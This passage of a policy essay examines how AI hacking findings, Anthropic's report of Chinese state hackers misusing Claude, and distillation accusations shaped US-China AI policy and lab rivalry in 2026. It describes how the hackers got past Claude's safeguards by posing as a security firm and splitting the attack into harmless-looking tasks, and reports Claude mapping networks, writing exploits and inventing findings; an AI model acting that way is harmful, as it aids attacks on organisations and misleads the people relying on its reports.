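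Anthropic said it could not separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had flagged the problem.

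Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the bypass and said it revealed only a few minor, known flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and the government has not published its own evidence. Anthropic's statement does not mention China. It objected mainly on grounds of fairness and process, arguing that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by leading developers. It also repeated its support for a law that would let the government block unsafe models through a transparent procedure.

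The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that one of the department's two legal grounds was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get hold of the models. The firm thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave this risk a factual basis in the public record, so published findings helped to make the government's legal case plausible. But a licence requirement for every foreigner, including those in allied countries, was "without precedent", and the department had long treated remote use of software as something other than an export. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with staff in Canada, went to court to challenge the directive.

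Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the directive on itself. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said the company had often described its product as a kind of weapon, and wrote that "eventually a government takes you at your word". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him and several people who found the directive self-defeating. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, found it absurd to ban Britons from America's best models while favouring the export of advanced chips to China. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the ban would push Chinese-born researchers at American labs to go home.

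On Sunday 14 June, security experts led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, published the letter against the controls. It had more than 40 signatures that evening and later more than 100. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that they addressed it to Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They also argued that the bypass had only unlocked defensive work, and that other models could do similar work, including Kimi 2.7, an open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

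The expert signatories also invoked adversaries, writing that American programmers and security teams needed such models to find and fix flaws "faster than our adversaries". The department wanted to keep a capability away from China, while the signatories wanted defenders to stay faster than attackers. Both based their arguments on the same abilities, and neither had to deny that a contest was under way.

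The experts had the better argument about Fable 5. If anyone can download a Chinese model that does the same work, barring foreigners from an American one denies China very little. Their argument is weaker for Mythos 5, because Kimi 2.7 could match what a narrow bypass unlocked, but that does not show it could match Mythos in a long attack on a network. The government nevertheless relaxed the rules for Mythos 5 first, on 26 June, when Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Starting with Mythos 5 was defensible because the partners were organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, whereas Fable 5 was open to the public.

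On 30 June the department withdrew the controls completely, 18 days after imposing them. Lutnick said the review had served to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic announced several changes at the same time:

- It added filters to Fable 5 that block more hacking-related requests. The filters would also send some ordinary coding work to an older model, Opus 4.8.
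- It agreed to give the government access to models and safeguards before release.
- It promised to share information about misuse and ways round its safeguards, and to put resources into joint research.
- It was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge how serious a bypass is.

It is not clear which of these the government had demanded, and Fox Business noted that neither side had explained what changed officials' minds. But the outcome looked much like the voluntary scheme in the executive order, except that Anthropic reached it under pressure and before the scheme's deadline. On 26 June another developer announced that, at the government's request, it too was releasing new models to a small group of trusted partners first.

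Rhetoric about the threat does not always lead to racing. Hawks often cite the threat to call for more speed, but the department cited it when it took two of America's strongest models out of use for more than two weeks. Ball speculated that people worried about AI wiping out humanity, perhaps including some of Anthropic's staff, might welcome the slowdown.

### Does a dangerous finding support deregulation?

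*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, gives the fullest account of how politicians use the AI race to argue against regulation. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that a country should put off safety rules until it has an unbeatable lead, because each month of extra speed adds more to its security than the rules would. Senator Ted Cruz expressed this view in 2025 when he said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

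The same person can warn about AI's dangers and argue for an AI race. Abiri quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei telling a 2023 Senate hearing that AI posed "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years. In the same testimony, Amodei argued that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries.

According to Abiri, the sacrifice makes sense only if the lead will last, if rules slow the labs down substantially, and if arriving first improves security more than haste damages it. Abiri rejects all three assumptions and gives the most direct evidence against the first. On Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on which answers people prefer, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The lead shrank even though America had about ten times China's computing capacity for AI.

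Abiri's evidence has some weaknesses. People's preferences between chatbots are a poor guide to hacking ability. Abiri also cites a knowledge test on which the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3, but gaps on such tests tend to close once the best models are near the top of the scale. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on whether rules slow companies down concerns environmental regulation. Requiring a chemical plant to cut its emissions is not very similar to requiring a lab to delay a model.

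The best case for the Regulation Sacrifice holds even if America's lead is temporary. If America gets a model like Mythos seven months before China, roughly the gap that IAPS estimated in April, American companies can use those months to repair thousands of flaws that Chinese hackers would otherwise find first. A compulsory 90-day review before anyone could use the model would waste almost half of that time, and China would not have to wait. Officials might also base the rules on last year's abilities and be slow to update them. On this view, a frightening hacking result makes delay more harmful, because it shows how much there is to repair.

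Abiri partly concedes this point, writing that the sacrifice "might prove rational" if a year of superiority let a country secure its critical infrastructure. A finding like the Mythos result makes that condition easier to meet, at least for cyber defence, so it is the best evidence that supporters of the sacrifice have.

But it supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. Defenders need early access to a model and help installing fixes, and a government can arrange both while keeping the model from everyone else. Anthropic did roughly this with Project Glasswing. Bessent credited Mythos with keeping America ahead when the public could not use it, so even he did not regard a restricted release as losing the race. A rule that gave trusted defenders access during the review would avoid most of the waste in the example above.

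Such a rule would still delay everyone else. If the 30 days in Trump's order were compulsory and every release came 30 days later, the delay would equal between a sixth and a third of the three-to-six-month lead Bessent described. But the delay would not grow with each new model, and the lab could keep training the next one in the meantime. The rule might slow labs more if they learn a lot from their customers, or if a shortage of government testers stretched the 30 days into 90.

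The danger of haste is the strongest argument against deregulation that the finding supports. A more capable model does more harm if a spy steals it or a criminal gets past its safeguards. The Commerce Department acted on this reasoning on 12 June when it treated an American model as a danger to America. Light regulation also did not spare Anthropic from disruption. The government had no established procedure for judging a bypass. It sent a letter on a Friday afternoon, and the company switched off its best models. A testing law might have caused less disruption, though one episode is weak evidence for that.

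A finding that an AI model is dangerously good at hacking is therefore a good reason to move quickly on defence, but a poor reason to exempt the most capable models from tests. It is hardly relevant to many other rules, such as those on privacy or employers' use of AI. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, similarly told Roll Call that the competition was real, but that people used it to "unlock" policies they ought to defend on their merits, such as overriding state laws.

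### Counts and text analyses of the debate

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often members of Congress cite dangerous-capability findings, or of which arguments they use them to support. The statements in the table are examples. Most were selected by journalists and politicians' press offices, who tend to pick striking remarks, so the table can't show which argument is most common.

The closest study, Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), covers 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped passages from the testimony into themes. One of the three main themes was "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are building technology that advances the country's values and interests. Leach gives examples of each theme but does not report how often it occurred.

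Leach also found that senators often repeated the industry's claims without the original qualifications. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the first hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer but could not do so yet. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". These claims were about benefits, but the caveats disappeared much as they did in the retelling of the Mythos test. Leach is openly critical of the industry, and another reader might have chosen different passages.

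*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) used Bloomberg Government data to track mentions of AI in bills, committee reports and briefings by Congress's research service. The Congress of 2019 to 2021 mentioned AI more than three times as often as the one before. That shows growing interest but not what legislators argued, because a bill to fund AI research and a bill to restrict it would each count as one mention.

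*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) uses a better method to analyse speeches on a different subject, AI and work, in 33 parliaments. Its coders recorded whether a speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity, and separately whether the speaker wanted regulation, investment, training or compensation. Each label had to be based on an explicit claim in the speech. Recording the two separately would be useful here because Bessent and Warner both argued from Mythos but asked for different things. Researchers could apply the same method to every speech in Congress that mentions China and AI, note which ones cite a finding, and compare the months before and after 7 April 2026. That would help show whether the findings changed what legislators asked for or mainly gave them new examples for old positions.

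## How are reports of Chinese misuse and copying used to argue for a harder line?

In November 2025, five months before it announced Mythos, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Three months later it accused three Chinese labs of copying Claude's abilities on a large scale. A speaker who cites the Mythos tests has to argue that an enemy could get such a model and would use it, but the espionage report describes an enemy that had already used Claude. The speaker still has to show who is ahead and why a particular policy would help, but those questions are easier to pass over when the speaker can name an opponent and say what it did.

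### What Anthropic said the hackers did

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got into a handful, or four according to Transformer's *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on*.

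The hackers chose the targets themselves. They told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then mapped the networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work and approving the attack.

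Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical" work. This became the report's most quoted figure, and it is easy to misread because it measures how much of the work Claude did, not how important that work was. The remaining work included choosing whom to attack, when to move from scouting to breaking in, and what to steal.

Claude also made things up. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. Most of the hackers' tools were ordinary open-source software. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its shorter summary, which had given the attack's speed as "thousands of requests per second". The page now refers to thousands of requests, often several per second.

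Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. But The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed out that the report neither explained how the company had identified the hackers nor named their targets. On 14 November Lin Jian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said he was not familiar with the report, objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said China opposed hacking.

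Anthropic gave some of its reasons a month later, in testimony to Congress. The hackers had used a sophisticated network to hide their location, their targets matched those that Chinese spies were known to pursue, and they kept Chinese working hours, stopping for lunch and on national holidays. These are the usual kinds of evidence for attributing an attack, and together they make Anthropic's conclusion plausible. But outsiders cannot check them, and a careful group from another country could imitate a Chinese work schedule.

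The report itself did not call for a harder line on China, and it did not mention chips or export controls. Anthropic advised security teams to use AI in defence and asked the industry to share more information about threats and improve its safeguards.

### Who cited the espionage report, and for what

One of the first prominent reactions came from Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, who wanted Congress to make AI regulation a national priority. "Guys wake the f up. This is going to destroy us," he wrote. Yann LeCun, then a leading AI scientist at Meta, replied that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to scare people into rules that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Regulatory capture means that an industry or firm gets rules written for its own benefit.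 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, had made a similar accusation against Anthropic.

LeCun's accusation is about motive and does not show that any fact in the report was wrong. He also had a stake, since Meta had built much of its AI strategy on open models. But he identified a real gap in the argument. The hackers had misused a closed model that its owner was monitoring, so the incident is not direct evidence that open models are more dangerous. One could argue that an open model would have been worse because nobody would have been watching the accounts, but that compares the incident with a hypothetical attack.

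Murphy did not reject the idea of a contest with China. In June 2025 he had called it a "fraud" to claim that regulation would lose America the race, and blamed the claim on companies that just wanted to make a profit. But in the same article he agreed that America should want the jobs and power that come with dominating AI. In Axios's summary (2025), his position was that America needs regulation to beat China.

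Other members of Congress used the report for many purposes. On 2 December Hassan and Ernst (2025), a Democratic and a Republican senator, asked the National Cyber Director in a letter what the government had done about the attack and how it would limit the next one. The House Homeland Security Committee called Anthropic to a hearing on 17 December (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). At the hearing, Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, cited the report and then criticised cuts at the cyber agency CISA and limits on skilled immigration. Shri Thanedar, another Democrat, wanted Congress to renew a law that protects companies when they share information about attacks. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman, had already told Bloomberg that defenders needed AI because people alone could not keep up.

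Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, used the incident most directly against China. Trump had recently agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips there. Magaziner said China had just launched the first AI-powered cyberattack "against our country" and asked whether anyone in the room would defend the sale. A few minutes later he asked the witnesses what regulation was needed to make companies build adequate safeguards. He used the same report to warn about China and to press for domestic rules, which hawks and regulators often treat as alternatives.

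Some details changed along the way, and most of the changes made the attack sound more American or more automatic:

- The committee's invitation, House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), described an attack "against the U.S. company". The hackers had misused Anthropic's product but had not broken into Anthropic.
- Hassan and Ernst wrote that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation "without any human involvement". They left out the approvals at key steps and the invented results.
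- After the hearing, Lee, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, gave the number of victims as "approximately 30 US targets". Anthropic's written testimony refers to "foreign governments and global companies".

Some of the targets may well have been American, because the list included major technology companies. But Hassan and Ernst had to ask whether the hackers had targeted American agencies or contractors, because this information was not in Anthropic's report. Spying on foreign governments is hostile, but it is a weaker reason for retaliation than an attack on the United States.

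### Anthropic's own case for a lead

Anthropic began using the incident to argue for a harder line less than three weeks after it published the report. On 2 December its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, told a Senate subcommittee that the security stakes of competing with China were "no longer conjecture or speculative", and cited the espionage campaign as evidence. In his testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), he asked for tighter limits on chips, including the H200, and on the machines that make them. He also wanted to stop Chinese companies from using American chips and models remotely, and to develop a common standard for trustworthy AI with allies. He said America and its allies should keep "as large of a lead as possible". The testimony repeats the 80 to 90 percent figure but does not mention that Claude invented some of its findings.

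None of these measures would clearly have stopped the hackers. Claude ran on computers in America, so they did not need Chinese chips. Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, and the hackers evaded this restriction by hiding their location.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, linked the hacking campaign to export controls at the House hearing. His written testimony acknowledged the campaign's limits, including the invented results and the lack of new attack methods. He argued that the hackers had used an American model because export controls had kept China from building one as good, and that this let Anthropic notice them, ban their accounts and warn their targets. If China could train equally strong models, Graham said, "We simply won't see the attacks coming."

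This is a much better argument than saying that China attacked us and so should not get chips. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in making it, because chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors. But Anthropic has given up some business for the same cause, since in September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are based in China.

### From copying to export controls

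Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Labs routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can also use it to gain abilities that another lab spent years developing, usually against that lab's terms of service.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation attacks on Claude. It said the three labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, mostly to copy its skills in reasoning, coding and using software tools. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical data, in some cases to particular researchers. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways round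 its access restrictions to harvest its models' answers.

DeepSeek is the Chinese lab that American politicians mention most, but by Anthropic's count it accounted for only about 150,000 exchanges, or 1% of the total. MiniMax, which is much less well known, had more than 13 million. The counts also do not show how much the copying helped, since a lab could learn a lot from a few well-chosen questions or very little from millions. Anthropic did not publish a comparison of the Chinese models with and without the copied material.

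Anthropic linked the finding to dangerous capabilities by arguing that copied models were "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of the originals. A Chinese model might then pick up Claude's hacking skills but not its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The prediction is reasonable, but the report includes no tests of the three labs' models to support it.

CyberScoop noted that Anthropic paired its findings with a renewed call for stronger export controls. Anthropic argued that chip controls had worked better than people thought. People had taken the rapid progress of Chinese labs as proof that the controls did not work, but much of that progress, it said, came from copying. It also argued that limiting chips would limit copying, because large-scale copying needs advanced chips.

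The first half of this argument is sound but limited. If a student does well by copying from a neighbour, the result is poor evidence of the student's own ability. The second half is weaker. Anthropic says labs distil because it takes a fraction of the time and cost of developing the same abilities independently, so distillation should appeal most to a lab that is short of chips. Tightening chip controls without stopping the copying may therefore give Chinese labs more reason to copy. The finding more directly supports better checks on who opens an account.

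Copying then became part of an older complaint about Chinese theft. On 25 June 2026 the House China committee held a hearing on economic espionage. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports testimony that China had been stealing American ideas for decades, most recently in AI, and that the Chinese military stood to benefit first. David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described a campaign that combined hacking, human spies, academic partnerships and investment. Treating copying as part of that campaign makes a lab that breaks a website's terms of service look much like a government that sends spies. John Yang, who heads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked the committee to use "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer", and some witnesses and lawmakers warned that broad measures against people of Chinese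 descent would damage American security.

On 15 July, two weeks after the government lifted its controls on Anthropic's own models, Chhabra told the Aspen Security Forum that America led China by six to nine months. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) quotes him as saying that without distillation the lead could have been "a year to 18 months". Congress was working on new export control bills at the time.

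Chhabra's figures are estimates from an interested party, and he puts the American lead higher than Bessent did in April. But if Chhabra is right, copying has shortened America's lead by six to nine months, which is about as long as the lead that remains. Stopping it would roughly double the lead without any new limit on chips. That may be hard, since Chhabra also said Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week that helped with distillation.

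In September, the FBI, the NSA and CISA backed the complaint in a joint advisory. It accused Chinese developers of copying American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AP (2026). This is a weaker charge than saying the government directed the copying. China's government rejected the accusations.

By November some legislators were more worried about Chinese models being sold than about how their makers had trained them. On 20 November John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, and Garbarino released a joint report on American companies that build their products on Chinese open models. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) lists possible unauthorised distillation as one of several subjects, along with the models' origins and the data that went into them. The committees also asked whether American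 firms had to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. If firms choose Chinese models because of price, a good American open model would reduce their use more than an export control would.

### The strongest case for a harder line

The best version of the hawks' case holds even if China is not about to win. It starts from the fact that a hostile state will use the best hacking model it can get, which the espionage report makes hard to deny. Defenders need time to repair flaws, and labs need time to test models before releasing them. A country with a large lead can take that time and still stay ahead. Holding back a new model for three months of testing uses up a third to a half of a six-to-nine-month lead, but only a sixth to a quarter of a 12-to-18-month lead. On this view, someone who is mainly worried about safety can want a lead because it gives labs and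 defenders time to be careful.

Chips are probably the easiest place to get such a lead. Chhabra told the Senate that the best American-designed AI chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that manufacturers made perhaps a hundred times as many of them. He thought China was level or ahead on electricity and had a strong supply of talent. Unlike racing, chip controls slow the rival down without requiring anyone in America to speed up, so a government could restrict chips and also make its own labs test more.

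One weakness in this case is that nothing obliges the leader to use the lead for caution. A lab may use the extra months to train its next model, which would speed up development without making it safer.

Graham's point about seeing attacks also weakens with time. If Chinese open models trail the best closed ones at hacking by only a few months, as AISI's figures suggest, hackers could probably have run something like the September 2025 campaign on a Chinese model by the middle of 2026, with no American company watching. The controls still help with the newest and most dangerous abilities, but the benefit for any given ability lasts only months.

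Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* predicts that Anthropic's decision to share Mythos mainly with American organisations will push excluded Chinese labs to keep pace by copying or by any other means. But it also expects the exclusion to give Beijing more reason to negotiate about AI security, and recommends that America combine competition with talks on selected issues.

### Is China racing at all?

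Some critics reject the hawks' claim that China is racing America to build advanced AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was one of the Cambridge researchers who distinguished the race narrative from an actual race in 2018. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that there is little evidence that China was in a race with America to build superintelligence, and that acting on the story could start one. The journalist Garrison Lovely made a sharper accusation in *China Hawks Are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024). A commission that advises Congress on China had just recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as capable people. Lovely objected that the commission had offered very little evidence that China was trying to do the same.

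A hawk can answer Ó hÉigeartaigh by citing Xi Jinping, whom Chhabra quotes telling the Politburo in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" and "firmly seize the initiative in AI". This shows that China wants to lead in AI, but not that it is hurrying to build superintelligence, which is the claim Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes. The better answer is that this claim matters less than it seems to, because Chinese hackers can do great damage with models far short of superintelligence, and Chinese labs can catch up with American ones whatever their government's ultimate goal is.

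One can reply to Lovely that a badly argued recommendation does not prove there is no race. "Manufacturing" also implies that hawks are inventing a race they know doesn't exist, when most of them may simply believe in it. Lovely's criticism of the commission's evidence still holds, because a government that proposes a Manhattan Project should have better grounds than a belief that there is a race.

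Both critics wrote before Anthropic published its reports, but the reports do not refute them. Governments spied on each other's companies long before AI, and would do so without any race to AGI. A lab that is behind has as much reason to copy if it wants to sell a cheap product as if it wants to dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues, who wrote in 2026 with this evidence available, still concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They want America to put safety first, both on its own and with China, and to avoid provoking the race.

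### Which policies follow from the facts

The reports support some policies almost directly. Others need premises that neither misuse nor copying can establish.

| Policy | What the reports contribute | What a speaker has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about attacks, and using AI in defence | A lab sees only the misuse of its own models, and attackers already use AI. | Very little |
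| Stricter checks on accounts | Hackers and copiers both got in under false pretences. | The checks would stop well-funded groups at an acceptable cost to ordinary customers. |
| Compulsory safeguards for labs | A determined group got round voluntary ones. | A law would produce better safeguards than the labs already have reason to build. |
| Tighter chip controls | Chinese hackers chose an American model, and copying hides how far behind Chinese labs would otherwise be. | Chips are what holds China back, and America would use the extra time well. |
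| Limits on Chinese models in American products | Some of these models may owe their abilities to copying. | Copied models are less safe, or give Beijing influence over their users. |
| Faster American development | Almost nothing | A new lead would last longer than it takes to copy. |

Chip controls are a defensible policy. The case for them depends mainly on how far behind China's chip industry is and on what America would do with a lead. It would be nearly as strong if the hackers in the espionage report had never used Claude.

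The call for faster development fits the evidence worst. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved almost half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Chinese labs depend on copying, each new publicly available American model gives them something better to copy. That is a reason to be careful about who gets access to the strongest models, and to doubt that releasing them sooner would help American labs pull ahead.

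## How do competing labs and the Chinese government respond?

Rivals can respond to a frightening test result by disputing it, trying to match the ability, or taking precautions, and they can do all three at once. In April 2026 OpenAI's leaders criticised the way Anthropic talked about Mythos while OpenAI was finishing a similar model. In September a Chinese spokesperson accused Anthropic's chief executive of "fearmongering", one day after China's security minister cited Mythos as a sign of danger to the country's infrastructure.

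A rival that matches a capability is racing only if it hurried, or cut its testing, because of what it had learned. Outsiders rarely see that happen. They see a sequence of dates, which would look much the same if the rival had been going to build a hacking model anyway.

### What Altman and Sacks said

In April 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called Anthropic's presentation of its Mythos model "fear-based marketing". He conceded that some of the concerns were real, so he was objecting to how Anthropic marketed the model, not denying that it was good at hacking.

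OpenAI and Anthropic were in a commercial fight at the time. That month OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, sent staff a memo saying that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and the belief that a small elite should control AI. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* describes the memo and notes that both companies might go public within the year. Anthropic had last reported annualised revenue of $30 billion and OpenAI $25 billion, although Dresser claimed that Anthropic's accounting inflated its figure by $8 billion. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replied that OpenAI's leaders "should stop caricaturing Anthropic" when the companies urgently needed to cooperate on safety.

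Altman has used frightening language himself. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in 2023 he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In April 2026, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, found the request unconvincing after a decade of alarms. But Altman could be inconsistent and still be right about Mythos, because a company that warns about a product only it can sell deserves more suspicion than one that warns about AI in general.

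David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, had made a harsher charge on 14 October 2025 in response to a post by Anthropic's Jack Clark. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as saying that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and was mainly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups. Sacks accused the company of fear-mongering again in April 2026.

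The October charge was about state laws. It cannot have been about Anthropic's espionage report or Mythos, because it came a month before the first and almost six months before the second. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, explains that Sacks feared a "patchwork" of state rules would stifle innovation and could make America lose the race. He called China the only other country with the talent and resources to "basically beat us in AI". In this argument against regulation, a lab's warnings are an obstacle to winning.

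Reid Hoffman, whose firm has invested in Anthropic, called the lab "one of the good guys". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said people were making inaccurate claims about the company's policies. He also agreed with Vice President JD Vance that America should maximise AI's helpful uses and minimise its harmful ones. Neither reply included evidence that Anthropic's warnings were accurate.

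### Truth, profit and rules

"Fear-based marketing" and "regulatory capture" are both claims about motive. A lab can publish a true finding, make money from the attention and lobby for rules that suit it, so the finding's truth, the lab's profit and its policy goals each need separate evidence.

According to company figures in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, Mythos reproduced flaws and built working exploits on the first attempt in 83.1% of cases. It could also find "tens of thousands" of flaws, whereas Opus 4.6 had found about 500 previously unknown ones in open-source software. Anthropic's own figures cannot settle a dispute about its honesty, so the best evidence that the Mythos finding was true comes from outside the company. Britain's AISI confirmed the ability in its own tests, and the security experts who opposed the export controls in June disputed only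 that the ability was unique.

OpenAI's behaviour also suggests that it took the danger seriously. According to Axios, it planned to give a similar model only to a small set of companies. If OpenAI had thought Anthropic's fears were just marketing, it could have embarrassed its rival by selling that model to everyone. It may have had other reasons for the restriction, such as avoiding blame for an attack, but the plan is hard to reconcile with a belief that there was no danger.

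It is less clear whether Mythos-class models would lead to a wave of attacks. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that leading AI models could reshape hacking and defence within months. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, wrote in mid-September that reports of software flaws had since reached record levels, but that nobody had yet seen a proportionate rise in attacks. A sceptic could argue from this that the fear was overdone. Anthropic could reply that restricting the model kept it from attackers while defenders fixed flaws. Three months of data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

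Publicity about Mythos probably did help Anthropic's business at first. The company gave some of the world's largest firms access to its newest model as the answer to a danger it had just announced. It offered partners up to $100 million in free use, an expensive but familiar way to win customers. Holding the model back may have cost less than it appeared to; Anthropic's Logan Graham told Axios that the company had never formally planned a general release of this version. In June, however, the reputation Mythos had gained made it easier for the government to justify the export controls on Anthropic's models, so this kind of publicity is a risky form of marketing.

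Nolan notes that Anthropic was the only major lab to back SB 53, a California law that requires more transparency from leading labs. Anthropic also opposed a federal proposal to block state regulation of AI for ten years. SB 53 is a poor example of regulatory capture, because it applies to Anthropic too and targets leading labs rather than the start-ups that Sacks wanted to protect. Anthropic's support for chip controls is a better example.

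OpenAI has pursued its own interests at least as actively. According to Platformer, the company lobbied against an earlier California safety bill and pressed the European Union to weaken its AI Act. It also backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability if its models caused serious harm, as long as it had not acted recklessly or intentionally and had published safety reports. Labs that publish warnings and labs that play them down therefore both want favourable rules.

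### OpenAI's restricted cyber models

OpenAI started a restricted programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, about two months before Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April. On the day of the announcement, an unnamed source told Axios that OpenAI was finalising a similar model for release through that programme. OpenAI's restricted models later included GPT-5.5-Cyber, which a Chinese minister named alongside Mythos in September.

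The dates do not support the claim that OpenAI hurried to produce a powerful hacking model because Anthropic had announced one. A lab cannot plan, train and nearly finish such a model in a day, and the programme for distributing it already existed. If either company copied the idea of a restricted release, it was more likely Anthropic, though both may have reached it independently because they faced the same problem.

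The dates do not rule out a reaction either. Axios and others had reported on Mythos's abilities before the official announcement, so OpenAI may have had some warning and could have shortened the final weeks of testing or brought forward a release. Showing that it did would require internal schedules from before and after the news, or an employee who saw the change. Without such evidence, the simplest explanation is that two labs with similar methods and computers reached the same ability at about the same time.

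If so, the six to 18 months that Graham forecast in a press interview on 7 April for other companies to release comparable models was probably too long, at least for OpenAI. Anthropic used the forecast to argue for openness, saying that security teams needed to know what was coming. A competitor could also read it as an estimate of how far it was behind Anthropic, though OpenAI had little need for that estimate.

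Altman later moved closer to Anthropic's position. On 12 September, five months after the "fear-based marketing" remark, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Their endorsements do not show that either man's company slowed down.

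### Moonshot takes hacking material out of its training data

The clearest precaution by a competitor came from Moonshot in China, one of the labs that Anthropic had accused of copying Claude. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026.

Removing such material probably makes a model worse at hacking but is unlikely to eliminate the skill, because much of it comes from general programming ability, which a lab selling a coding model will not want to remove.

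The method suits a company that lets anyone download its models. A lab that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests and ban accounts, but it loses both safeguards over copies that others download. Users can also train a downloaded model to stop refusing requests. Adding knowledge that the model never learned is harder, though a capable group could collect hacking material and train the model on it. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro for download on 4 November, so outsiders can now attempt this.

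Moonshot said it wanted to limit misuse, and nobody seems to have linked its decision to a particular American finding. The British and American testing institutes had assessed the hacking ability of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, in July, which may have drawn the company's attention to the problem. China's internet regulator had issued new guidance on AI risks in September. Moonshot may also have wanted to reassure foreign customers. The change shows that a Chinese lab competing hard with American labs was willing to risk a weaker model for safety, but it is not evidence that American warnings made the lab cautious.

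### Chen Yixin names two American models

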